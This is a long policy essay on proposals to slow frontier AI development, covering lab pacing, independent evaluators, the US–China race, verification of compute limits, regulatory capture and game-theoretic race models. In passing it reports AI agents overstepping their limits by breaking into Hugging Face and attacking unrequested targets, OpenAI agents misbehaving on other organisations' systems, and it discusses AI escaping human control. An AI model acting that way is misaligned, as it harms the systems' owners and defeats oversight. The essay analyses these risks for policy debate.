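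A proposal can be right even if the company making it profits, but Anthropic's position affects which kind of slowdown it is likely to favour. If every lab slows by the same amount, the leader stays in front. Amodei says an advantage of coordinated pacing is that developers would gain time for safety work without losing their commercial advantage, but a rival in third place might see that as a way to preserve the current ranking. In Anthropic's defence, it had already lost government business by refusing the Defense Department's demands. Amodei has also since outlined legislation that would let governments impose limits on Anthropic, partly conceding Karpf's point that the industry can't restrain itself.

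Karpf also doubts the comparison with banks, because bank supervisors are effective only when backed by serious government penalties. An evaluator at Anthropic can report a broken promise but can't fine the company or stop a training run. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small for the job and too close to the people it would oversee, and that the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify it. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts lab staff. Anthropic says that evaluators should not depend on it financially, yet it is paying Accenture to evaluate it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company would prefer pooled or government funding.

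These weaknesses limit what evaluators can enforce more than what they can reveal. In November METR reported that Anthropic was using AI to speed up model development significantly. According to NPR, the report led some people in the field to call for new regulation of AI that builds its own successors. METR has ties to Anthropic but still published findings that could lead to laws the company doesn't want.

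### Slowing down without a speed limit

None of the four leaders said on 12 September how much they would need to slow down, and Berkowitz observed at the time that they had yet to agree on what "slow" meant. Two months later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. The independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first in the world and GPT-6.2 Astra second. To a sceptic, it looks as if the firms are still racing and are only more courteous about it.

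Amodei's defenders can reply that he never proposed to stop releasing models. In his September essay, he warned that progress would "still seem fast", and he wants enough time between models for safety work, however strong the next model is. Public releases are also a poor measure of recursive self-improvement, the danger that worries him most. A lab could sell a model to customers without using it in its own research, or withhold it from customers while using it to build a successor, and only the second would contribute to recursive self-improvement.

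This answers the charge of hypocrisy but makes the promise very hard to break. If labs can release a new flagship model every few months and still count as pacing themselves, outsiders need another way to tell whether a lab has slowed down. OpenAI has published data on how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, has changed over time, and Mowshowitz calls this "an excellent sign". Such figures could help outsiders follow the rate of progress, although skill at predicting text is only a rough guide to what a model can do. The labs would still have to agree on a maximum rate and let someone check it, and by early December they had not announced such a limit.

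## The case for keeping up the pace

Some people are glad that the labs haven't agreed to limit their pace. They think slower development would lead to more deaths and less economic growth, that competition limits each firm's power and keeps prices down, and that China would overtake the United States if America slowed down. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made most of this case in *AI Will Save the World* in June 2023. SiliconANGLE's *Actually, AI will save the world, not destroy it* (2023) called his view almost utopian, since he expected AI to make people more capable and to solve many of humanity's oldest problems. He dismissed the fear that AI might decide to kill people, arguing that software has no desires of its own. He wanted large companies to build AI as fast as they could, with start-ups and open-source developers free to compete against them.

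One part of the essay has aged badly. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 may not have wanted anything in the human sense, but they attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. The other arguments don't depend on that point, and the Trump administration now makes several of them. Two days after Amodei's September essay, Donald Trump told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). David Sacks, who chairs Trump's council of science and technology advisers, said "I think this is becoming a panic" in an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to most of the competitors, advised, "Run as fast as you can" (Slashdot, 2026, *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development*).

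### What a delay would cost

Amodei wants a slowdown but takes the medical argument against it seriously. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

About 60 million people die each year. If AI will eventually prevent a quarter of those deaths, and delaying AI by a year delays that benefit by a year, then roughly 15 million people would die whom AI would have saved without the delay.

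That is a little under 0.2% of the people now alive. So if the same delay lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.2 percentage points, it would prevent more deaths on average than it caused, even without counting future generations. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, according to Axios. On his figure, a year's delay would need to remove only a fiftieth of the danger. Andreessen thinks there is almost no such danger, so he sees no benefit from delay that could offset the 15 million deaths. This disagreement about risk could divide the two sides over delay even if they valued curing cancer equally.

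The calculation probably overstates the harm of slowing down, because a year's delay in AI wouldn't necessarily delay cures by a year. Doctors still have to test a new drug on patients, which takes years however quickly a model designed it. People could also keep using existing models while research slowed. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) defines pacing as running frontier research below its maximum speed while continuing to deploy AI.

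Growth compounds, which raises the cost of waiting. The economist Tyler Cowen built much of his book *Stubborn Attachments* (2018) on this point. If AI raised the world's annual growth from 3% to 4%, starting a year later would leave output about 1% lower in every later year, a loss of more than $1 trillion a year at the economy's present size. Cowen also argued in 2023 that nobody who saw the first printing presses could have predicted their effects, and that detailed forecasts of an AI catastrophe deserve similar distrust. But detailed forecasts of cures and growth deserve the same distrust, and people who can't predict a technology's effects have a reason to want time to observe them.

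Parrack doubts that a slower pace would delay general AI much. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks or months, and the company has notified more than 100 organisations that its agents may have misbehaved on their systems. A lab that avoided such accidents might reach general AI no later than one that rushed. This is plausible for a modest slowdown, though one company's bad year is thin evidence. It can't be true of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for, since no lab has lost that much time to accidents.

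### Rivals as a check on power

A monopoly over general AI would be dangerous even if the technology did exactly what its owner wanted. The owner could set the price and choose who had access, and competition limits both powers. Stanford University's AI Index found that the price of using a model about as good as the original ChatGPT fell roughly 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Cheaper chips and better algorithms explain much of that fall, but a monopolist would have had less reason to pass the savings on.

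The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic is a good test of whether rival companies limit one another's power. When Anthropic refused the department's demands, OpenAI stepped in within hours. People who fear powerful companies can welcome this, because no single firm was able to dictate terms to an elected government. But the same rivalry made Anthropic's refusal much less effective, as anyone worried about autonomous weapons will notice.

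Competition also needs newcomers. In *The Little Tech Agenda* (2024), Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz, who invest in start-ups, call bad government policy the greatest threat to small technology companies. On 30 November 2026, Sacks objected more specifically to a proposed safety rule for models above 10²⁵ computing operations. The leading models use roughly 100 times as much computing, so the rule would also cover models well below the frontier. Sacks warned that the cost of complying would weigh most on smaller developers and give richer labs an edge, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. This is a good objection to setting the threshold so low, but it has much less force against a rule that covers only the largest models.

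Sacks doesn't object to labs slowing themselves down. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that he told the two companies they can simply agree not to build superintelligence if they don't want it. This advice is hard to follow because antitrust law might forbid such an agreement, and Sacks opposes an exemption, which he said would let them "form a cartel". He also opposes an approval process that would replace product liability. In *Frontier Overhangs*, Ben Thompson (2026) thinks the labs' wish to slow down may be sincere, but that the extra time would also help them strategically.

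Sacks thinks that market pressure and product liability, which lets injured people sue, already discipline the labs. Such suits will become easier in the European Union from 9 December 2026, when standalone software will count as a product under strict liability and an injured person will not need to prove the maker was careless. The prospect of paying damages might well have made OpenAI contain its agents better, but it would do less to prevent a catastrophe whose damages no company could pay.

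Competition is better at limiting each firm's power than at limiting the danger of what the firms build. If ten firms each ran a 1% risk of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be almost 10%. Rapid progress can also end the competition, because AI that quickly improves itself could turn a small lead into a monopoly. People who value competition as a check on power therefore have their own reason to want AI's self-improvement to go slowly.

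### If America slows and China doesn't

Most of the political dispute is about China. In 2023, Andreessen said that his conversations about AI in Washington went very differently once somebody mentioned China (Mollman, 2023, *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. ‘go very differently’*). Treasury Secretary Bessent said that America can't pause because China won't, and that if the Chinese pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters". *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) took the same side against Amodei.

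*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes Amodei agreeing with Bessent about the "grave danger" of a Chinese lead. Amodei expects projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party to run the risks that American companies are trying to prevent. Even if those projects avoided disaster, he thinks they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Unlike Bessent, he thinks democracies can still slow down by as much as their lead. Bessent's premise rules out a long pause by America alone, but not a short one.

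### How far behind China is

China's models are not far behind American ones, and Parrack puts the American lead in research at a few months. The gap in computing power is much wider, about nine to one, which Parrack describes as a lead of several years.

Chinese-made chips won't close that gap soon. The Decoder cites an analysis in which Huawei reaches only 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The nine-to-one figure is less lopsided because it compares all the computing power in each country, including the many foreign chips that Chinese firms own. Even that ratio may understate what Chinese labs can use, since they also rent American chips in data centres abroad.

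More computing power should mean faster research. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, and that this might make its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. The gain in speed is smaller than the gain in computing power because researchers can't split every problem into parts that run side by side. The two figures fit a rule that speed rises with the square root of computing power, so four times as many chips would double the speed.

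An American lab moving at 1.9 times China's speed would add almost a month to its lead every month, but that doesn't seem to have happened. DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's best model in January 2025, and almost two years later the best Chinese models still trail by only months. In a policy paper on where the two countries might stand in 2028, Anthropic attributes this to distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and to the evasion of export controls. It thinks American policy could stop both and lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. Chinese researchers may also make better use of the chips they have, which export controls wouldn't change.

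Anthropic has an interest in this diagnosis, because blocking Chinese competitors would help its business. But it has also lost customers by acting on the diagnosis. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies anywhere in the world whose majority owners are based in China or other restricted regions, according to Chhabra's (2025) Senate testimony on Anthropic's behalf. Chhabra called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap.

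### Spending an eight-month lead

Suppose the leader is eight months ahead and both sides normally progress at the same rate. If the leader stops improving its models for six months while the follower continues, its lead shrinks to two months. If it stops for twelve months, the follower catches up after eight and is four months ahead by the end.

The result changes if the follower has been learning from the leader's published models. If half of the follower's progress comes from its own research and half from copying, and the leader has published everything it has, the follower will have nothing left to copy once it catches up. Its speed therefore halves after eight months, and it ends the year two months ahead instead of four.

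Copying might also become easier during the delay, since the follower would have longer to study each model. If copying became twice as productive, the follower would gain a month and a half every month and catch up in a little over five months. If the leader instead blocked copying from the start, the follower would have only its own research and would gain half a month every month.

| Source of the follower's progress | After a six-month delay | After a twelve-month delay |
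|---|---|---|
| Its own research only | Leader 2 months ahead | Follower 4 months ahead |
| Half research, half copying | Leader 2 months ahead | Follower 2 months ahead |
| Half research, half copying, with copying twice as productive during the delay | Follower about 10 days ahead | Follower just over 3 months ahead |
| Half research, half copying, until the leader blocks copying | Leader 5 months ahead | Leader 2 months ahead |

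Whether the leader can wait without losing its lead depends on both how long it waits and how well it protects its models. A leader that can't prevent copying may lose its position in six months, while one that can could wait a year and stay ahead. Complete protection is unrealistic, because any company that sells access to a model also sells its outputs. A lab could keep its best models for internal use, but it would lose revenue and would still have to stop spies from stealing them. Parrack regards the American lead as illusory until labs can prevent such theft, and counts time to improve security among the benefits of pacing.

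The contest also continues after the delay ends. If the leader's computing power makes its research 1.9 times as fast as the follower's, and the follower can no longer make up the difference by copying, the leader could recover from a four-month deficit in about four and a half months. That would be reassuring in an ordinary market, but Bessent fears what China might do during those months.

### What a lead would buy

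Bauschard, who teaches debate, calls Amodei's argument "an incomplete link chain". A country may have the best model and still lag in cyber defence, robotics or manufacturing. Drones, for example, require minerals, factories and trained soldiers, which a higher benchmark score doesn't provide. A lead is dangerous if it lets one country do something another can't resist, such as disabling its weapons with a cyberattack it can't detect or recover from. A four-month lead on a general ranking might or might not make that possible.

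Parrack's figures support the idea that having the best model isn't all that matters. Suppose America has nine units of computing power and China has one. If China devotes half a unit to research and America matches that amount, America has 8.5 units left for running AI in its economy and armed forces, while China has half a unit, a ratio of 17 to 1. If the two countries' models were about equally good, America could run far more AI workers and defenders.

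Recursive self-improvement weakens both replies, because it might make a small lead decisive before factories or numbers mattered. Amodei takes that possibility seriously, which is partly why he won't accept a longer delay. But Bauschard finds it odd to use this argument against China, because Amodei warns that advanced AI may escape human control, yet assumes the systems will obey the Chinese government when he discusses a Chinese victory. If nobody can control them, neither country gains by building them first.

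The race might even start the war that each side hopes to deter. Bauschard cites a 2025 report from FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, which warned that Chinese leaders might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if they believed American companies were close to general AI. By contrast, Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* favours a longer American lead because it would buy time to manage the risks and give America more leverage in negotiations. Both effects are possible, because a comfortable lead gives the leader time to negotiate but also gives the follower a reason to act before the lead grows.

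### How China answered

China's government described the September calls to slow down as fearmongering from a "Cold War playbook", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said that "malicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI and serve nobody's interests.

In his essay, Amodei called a Chinese lead a grave danger, and he wants to keep controls on the chips that China needs. If both countries then slowed by the same amount, China would stay behind. A country that is behind has little reason to agree to this unless it fears losing control of AI more than it dislikes second place, or gets something in return, such as access to chips. Giving China that access would mean lifting a restriction that Amodei considers essential.

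Xi Jinping took a milder tone on his state visit to Washington later that month, saying that AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). During the visit, the two governments agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. *Urgent* (2026), a short, neutral report from China's state news agency Xinhua, also announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round due in November. The report contained none of the Foreign Ministry's complaints.

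The channel could be useful in an emergency. If a swarm of American agents attacked a Chinese power company, American officials could explain that no one had ordered it and share what they knew about stopping it. That might prevent mistaken retaliation. The channel would also give officials some practice in exchanging facts about AI that embarrass their own side, which any stricter agreement would require.

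The September exchange also weakens Bessent's claim that the Chinese won't pause. China had rejected an American company's plan that would have kept it in second place, and Trump had just rejected a slowdown for the United States. Neither government has shown how it would respond to a serious offer of equal limits from the other. Before the summit, *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism* (Hyams, 2026) urged both governments to treat safety as a shared priority. The security consultant John Strand told TechRadar that a slowdown works only if each side believes the other will slow down too.

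### What a joint limit would require

Neither government would trust the other to comply with a limit on training. To verify compliance, inspectors would need to know how many advanced chips each country had, where they were, and what they were being used for. To verify a limit on recursive self-improvement, they would also need to know something about the research inside each lab.

| What inspectors need to know | How they could find out | What exists now |
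|---|---|---|
| The number of advanced chips | Factory and sales records, a register of chips, spot checks | Makers' records, with gaps where smugglers operate, but no shared register |
| The location of large data centres | Satellite images and electricity use | Governments can already find very large sites |
| Whether chips are training a model or serving customers | Tamper-resistant records, and rerunning samples of the work | Research designs and early prototypes |
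| How far AI is speeding up research | Evaluators with access to staff and records | Small teams at Anthropic and OpenAI, but no joint American and Chinese system |

The third task is the hardest technically. In one design, chips would regularly record a fingerprint of the model they were training. An inspector could later choose a short stretch of the training, rerun it, and check whether the fingerprints matched. Both countries would have to trust the machine that did the rerun, because it would handle one side's most valuable secrets. The inspector would also need to confirm that no chip had been left out of the records.

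Modern training is harder to detect because, during reinforcement learning, chips spend much of their time producing answers, just as they do when serving customers. Better algorithms are even harder to detect, since a researcher can memorize one and take it elsewhere.

Verification only has to catch violations large enough to matter before the other side can respond. If research speed rises with the square root of computing power, a secret site with 1% of a country's chips would work at a tenth of the country's full speed, so it would need five years to make six months of full-speed progress. The rule may not hold at such a small scale, and a stolen model would give the site a head start. Still, if inspectors could account for nearly all the chips, cheating would be a slow and risky way to get ahead.

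Noahpinion recommends that governments speed up work on verification tools now, so that countries that distrust each other can make agreements later. The Toda Peace Institute wants the UN General Assembly to start a process for verifying frontier AI, based on decades of arms control experience, before the next major leap in capability. Under its proposal, a body whose legitimacy extends beyond the democracies would have the power to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. The United States and China would both have to let that body into their most secret laboratories. Work on the tools can start without this consent to inspections, and the United States could begin it during a delay short enough to preserve its lead.

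## The case that corporate power and hype are the problem

People who want to slow the race and people who want to win it mostly agree that general AI would give its first owner enormous power. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think this view overrates capability, because people and organisations take years to make use of a new technology. The political scientist Dave Karpf and the writer Cory Doctorow object instead that a few companies already have too much power and shouldn't set the terms of their own slowdown.

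### Why a better model may change little at first

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor reject the view of AI as "akin to a separate species". They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word "normal" doesn't mean that AI is unimportant. In slides with the same title, Narayanan divides the development and adoption of AI into stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model, and companies build it into products, such as an AI code editor. Individuals try the products, and people adapt their work to them only later. Competition between labs speeds up the early stages but has much less effect on how fast a hospital or a court changes its procedures.

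Some of the delay comes from testing. Cotra and Narayanan, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, discuss self-driving cars, which have to drive in real traffic before their makers can learn how they fail. This takes time, and people may not want to be test subjects while engineers fix the faults.

Businesses also need consistency. Suppose two AI agents each process 95% of invoices correctly, but one fails only on handwritten invoices and the other fails at random. A company can give the first agent all its printed invoices, but someone has to check everything the second one does. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a paper in which Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues propose measuring reliability separately from accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind.

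If they are right, being first is worth less than the labs expect. A lab that reaches some medical capability six months before its rival gains little if hospitals need five years to adopt it, since by then they can buy from either. The American economy gave this view some support in the spring of 2026. *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, by the journalist Derek Thompson (2026), asked whether AI is normal. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) replied that he agreed with them about jobs: growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment was rising even in occupations that had looked vulnerable. But Anthropic's rapid revenue growth shows that some customers are adopting AI quickly, although paying for a model is only an early step toward reorganising work around it.

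The argument is weakest where people can use AI without waiting for others to adopt it. A lab can use a new model in its own research as soon as it finishes training. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves point out that an attacker can cause harm without going through slow organisational adoption.

### What they make of this year's progress

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July speech to machine learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) said "We're not AI skeptics." He thinks the framework holds "unless and until" something such as recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. By November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expected capabilities to keep improving quickly. They also announced a nonprofit whose work will include measuring progress toward recursive self-improvement. They accept that AI has advanced rapidly on tasks where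 success is easy to check, but see "a growing chasm" between those and open-ended tasks.

Their main evidence is an experiment from the summer, reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave each of two AI agents the central question of an unpublished research paper, along with six days and $3,000 to spend on running the model. The people who had written the unpublished papers then graded what the agents wrote. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the graders rejected both of the agents' papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half their budget. When AI reviewers pointed out faults in the research, the agents added caveats instead of trying a better approach.

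Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the work and may have preferred their own methods. The main tests used Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic has released stronger models since. But a separate test in October had a similar result. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to discover a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human researchers' improvement. OpenAI's own figures look more favourable. Without human help, its agents completed 46% of research tasks that last two to four hours, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). The results are compatible, because an agent that can finish a task of a few hours may still be unable to direct a week-long project.

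AI could still have a large effect on the race. If engineering takes 70% of a research team's time and agents reduce that to almost nothing, the team would work more than three times as fast, even if people still did everything else at their usual speed. The experiments are good evidence that AI could not yet replace researchers in mid-2026, but a lab could pull ahead of its rivals without replacing its researchers.

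### Stronger defences instead of slower labs

Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that a slowdown would achieve much. They think publicly available models trail the frontier by a few months at most, so restricting the best models delays misuse by no longer than that. To delay it longer, governments would have to license models and restrict open-weight ones, and might have to keep expanding their powers as AI improved.

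They would rather spend money on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. Governments could help hospitals and power grids find and fix flaws in their software, and improve the screening of orders for synthetic biology materials. These defences work whichever model an attacker uses. One precedent is automated software testing, which has long found flaws faster than people can. Anyone could download these tools, but defenders had an advantage because they had deeper access to their own systems.

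Aguirre compares AI chips to enriched uranium, but Kapoor and Narayanan think AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck. The two sides are partly talking about different problems. Chip controls could slow the training of new frontier models, but they can't recall model weights that a company has already published, which anyone can copy for almost nothing.

Resilience is less convincing as a defence against a superintelligence that escapes control, because it might find an attack that nobody had prepared for. Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that the US government has a poor record on this kind of work. According to a review on the legal site Jotwell, they object to aggressive safety laws, such as the one California's governor vetoed in 2024, but not to laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

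### Are the warnings a sales pitch?

Kapoor and colleagues complain that some of the industry's strongest critics share its belief that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle. Sinha (2026) similarly argues in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* that panic about rogue machines and utopian hype rest on the same flawed metaphors. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi trace those ideas to 1990s science fiction. Critics of this kind can still consider AI dangerous. In *Big AI to humanity*, Butterick (2026), a lawyer who is suing AI companies, finds science-fiction scenarios unhelpful for making policy but thinks it plausible that AI could break out of its restrictions.

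Doctorow (2026), in *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses*, offers a more cynical explanation. Customers can easily switch chatbots, so a lab that stops improving its model loses them to whoever releases a better one. He calls this a "Red Queen's Race", after the Lewis Carroll character who must keep running to stay in the same place. The labs could escape by agreeing not to compete, but antitrust law forbids that, and they would lose customers to Chinese open-weight models anyway. Doctorow thinks warning of superintelligence could solve both problems for the labs, if a frightened government let them stop competing and banned the Chinese models.

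Doctorow's account of switching costs is persuasive, and it supports the labs' claim that no firm can easily slow down alone. It explains the labs' recent proposals less well. Amodei opposes a moratorium, and the bill to ban superintelligence came from Bernie Sanders, a critic of the industry. Doctorow also dismisses the models as word-guessing programs, which is hard to reconcile with the Hugging Face breach.

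*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) answers the charge of hype by pointing out that many researchers outside the AI companies are also worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, more than half put the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10% or higher. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's CEO, was discussing the danger in 2013, before he worked in technology. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he hired an adviser who proposed a coalition of labs to avoid an arms race. His fear of a race therefore predates Anthropic, so it is hard to explain as a way of selling the company's products.

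Karpf believes that Amodei means what he says, but thinks all three steps of his plan would benefit Anthropic and that the company would revise them if they got in its way. He also asks who will pay the embedded evaluators. If Anthropic's backers pay them as much as Anthropic's own staff earn, he argues, they will depend on the industry they are judging, and if they earn a fifth as much, they will eventually apply for jobs there. Karpf compares the arrangement to Enron's relationship with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

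Karpf wants government enforcement instead. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who says the agency could be much more aggressive under its existing powers. Those powers cover deceptive business practices, so the agency might be able to punish a lab for breaking a published safety promise.

### How a safety rule can protect the biggest labs

Regulatory capture occurs when firms shape the rules that govern them to protect themselves from rivals. It can happen without bribery or even bad faith. Officials who want to regulate frontier AI need advice from people who understand it, many of whom work at the leading labs. The labs naturally recommend the tests they already run, and Karpf makes this complaint about Amodei. If the law then requires those tests, the labs have little to change, while a newcomer has to build a testing team before it can sell anything.

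The same testing costs would take a much larger share of a newcomer's revenue. If testing costs $50 million a year, that is less than 0.1% of revenue for a lab earning $68 billion a year, Anthropic's recent rate, but half the revenue of a start-up earning $100 million.

A licensing requirement delays releases. An established lab can keep selling its older models while it waits for permission to release the next one, but a start-up whose only product is awaiting approval earns nothing and still has to pay its staff. The official who grants licences may also prefer familiar applicants, since he would get more blame for approving a model that caused a disaster than credit for approving a useful one.

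A compute threshold that starts out fair can become a burden later. If the price of computation halves every two years, a training run that costs $100 million today will cost $25 million in four years. A threshold written for very large companies would then cover much smaller ones. If compliance costs drive these smaller companies out of business or push them to join a larger lab, the remaining labs will have even more influence over the next set of rules.

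EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) adds that a voluntary slowdown could help the leading firms head off stricter laws such as the Sanders–Casar bill.

Defenders of regulation reply that lawmakers can exempt small firms. If a rule covered only training runs costing more than $500 million, $50 million of testing would add less than 10% to the cost of any covered run. Lawmakers could also raise the threshold as computing gets cheaper. An exemption addresses the complaint about cost but creates a safety gap, because a small firm might build a dangerous model cheaply by using better algorithms or copying a larger lab's work.

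### The complaints of August 2026

In August the White House and the leading AI companies agreed on a voluntary framework for the government to review frontier models before release, but the administration decided not to publish it. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the details. The framework reportedly covered closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities that posed a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either term.

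Open-weight models appeared to be exempt from review. Some people expected this to help the smaller companies that make them catch up, but others feared that customers would turn to closed models that looked "government-approved". An exempt firm avoids the cost of a review but can't reassure its customers by passing one. The government could reduce this problem by letting exempt developers volunteer for the same review for free.

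Keeping the threshold secret is harder to defend, because a start-up can't plan to stay below it if it doesn't know where the threshold is, and outsiders can't check whether officials apply it equally. The exemption also didn't cover the models that most worried policymakers in Washington, the open-weight releases from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

These complaints don't prove that the big labs captured the process. Donald Trump ordered the framework, the director of the National Security Agency was to decide which models it covered, and the labs accepted possible delays of up to 30 days. The fear of losing customers was a prediction by companies that Nolan doesn't name. But the smaller labs had good reason to object to a closed meeting between officials and their largest competitors. Exempting small firms protects them only if the rule is public and customers don't treat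 government review as a mark of quality.

### More competitors, or one rule for all of them

Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* describes two or perhaps three labs consolidating into an oligopoly with access to the best models. People who fear concentrated power want more competitors, including open-weight developers. Many who fear a race see an advantage in having only a few labs, because fewer labs could agree more easily. With three labs, only three pairs have to trust each other, but with ten labs, 45 pairs do. In some mathematical models of AI races, extra rivals also add to the danger.

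But having fewer competitors doesn't guarantee caution. Boeing had only one major rival in large passenger jets, and EconoTimes blames the pressure to catch up with Airbus for Boeing's decision to hide the limitations of its 737 Max, a decision that led to deaths. A common rule could work with many firms. If there were ten labs, each would have to satisfy one regulator instead of trusting nine rivals.

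| Measure | Effect on the leading firms' power | Effect on the race |
|---|---|---|
| Let the labs agree to slow down together | Increases it, because they decide when to compete | Slows it if they keep their word |
| License every frontier model | Increases it if newcomers can't afford to comply | Slows the labs that need licences |
| Encourage open-weight models | Reduces it by giving customers an alternative | Helps followers catch up and makes a slowdown harder to enforce |
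| Set one public limit for all large labs | Takes the decision away from them but may preserve their lead | Slows every lab it covers |
| Invest in resilience | Changes little | Leaves the pace alone but reduces some of the harm |

The two camps disagree most sharply over open-weight models. Doctorow values them because customers can run them without depending on a large American lab. People who want to limit dangerous capabilities object to that same independence, because no regulator can withdraw a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

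Karpf and the supporters of a binding law agree more about who should set a limit, since both want governments to decide. A government limit on the largest labs would give each side part of what it wants, but it would not make those labs any smaller. Governments would need separate measures for that, such as preventing Google and Microsoft from owning shares in Anthropic.

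## What mathematical models of AI races predict

The idea that extra rivals make a race more dangerous comes partly from mathematical models. The modeller specifies what each lab wants, knows and can do, then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no lab would gain by changing its own choice while the others kept theirs. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone, as in a race to the bottom, where every lab cuts safety because its rivals might, and none would gain by stopping alone. The models can show what someone has to believe to expect a race, and when a lab that cares only about profit would slow down anyway, but they can't show how real labs behave.

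### How a close rival makes the leader careless

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

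A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 if anybody's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the payoff is 1 − e, where e (enmity) is how much the team minds losing. Teams don't care who wins when e = 0, and consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by 0.2. If the leader chooses a safety level s, the follower can overtake only by setting its own safety just below s − 0.2, which would give it a payoff of about s − 0.2. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is s × (1 − e). The follower therefore stays back as long as

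s × (1 − e) ≥ s − 0.2, which simplifies to s ≤ 0.2 / e.

The leader chooses as much safety as it can without losing. In general, its safety level equals the gap divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

With an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. The follower's payoff is then 0.2 whether or not it overtakes. If the leader chose 0.5 instead, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.3, for a payoff of just under 0.3, compared with 0.25 if it lost. The leader therefore accepts a 60% chance of disaster to keep the follower from overtaking it at an even greater risk.

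Lower enmity makes the race safer because the follower has less reason to take risks. With the same gap and an enmity of 0.2, the leader could be completely safe and still win. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams build trust, share discoveries or merge into joint projects. By the same reasoning, Google's stake in Anthropic might make their contest a little safer, because Google would lose less if Anthropic won. That shared interest is also much of why people who worry about concentrated corporate power dislike the stake.

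### Why knowing the standings can add danger

The follower in this example knew how far behind it was, so it could work out exactly how much safety to give up. Cutting safety is a worse bet when no team knows its own capability or any other team's.

If two teams have an enmity of 0.5 and their capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, both choose complete safety. A team that cuts its safety by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by about one point, and winning instead of losing is worth at most 0.5 to it. But the cut also adds a one-point risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, and the loss from that risk is always at least as large as the gain.

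The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these chances of disaster for the same enmity and range of capabilities:

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everybody knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Three | 33% | 63% | 53% |
| Five | 60% | 72% | 67% |

When every team knows the others' capabilities, the danger comes from close races. A leader only 0.05 ahead in capability would choose a safety level of 0.1. When each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take risks because they know they are unlikely to win otherwise.

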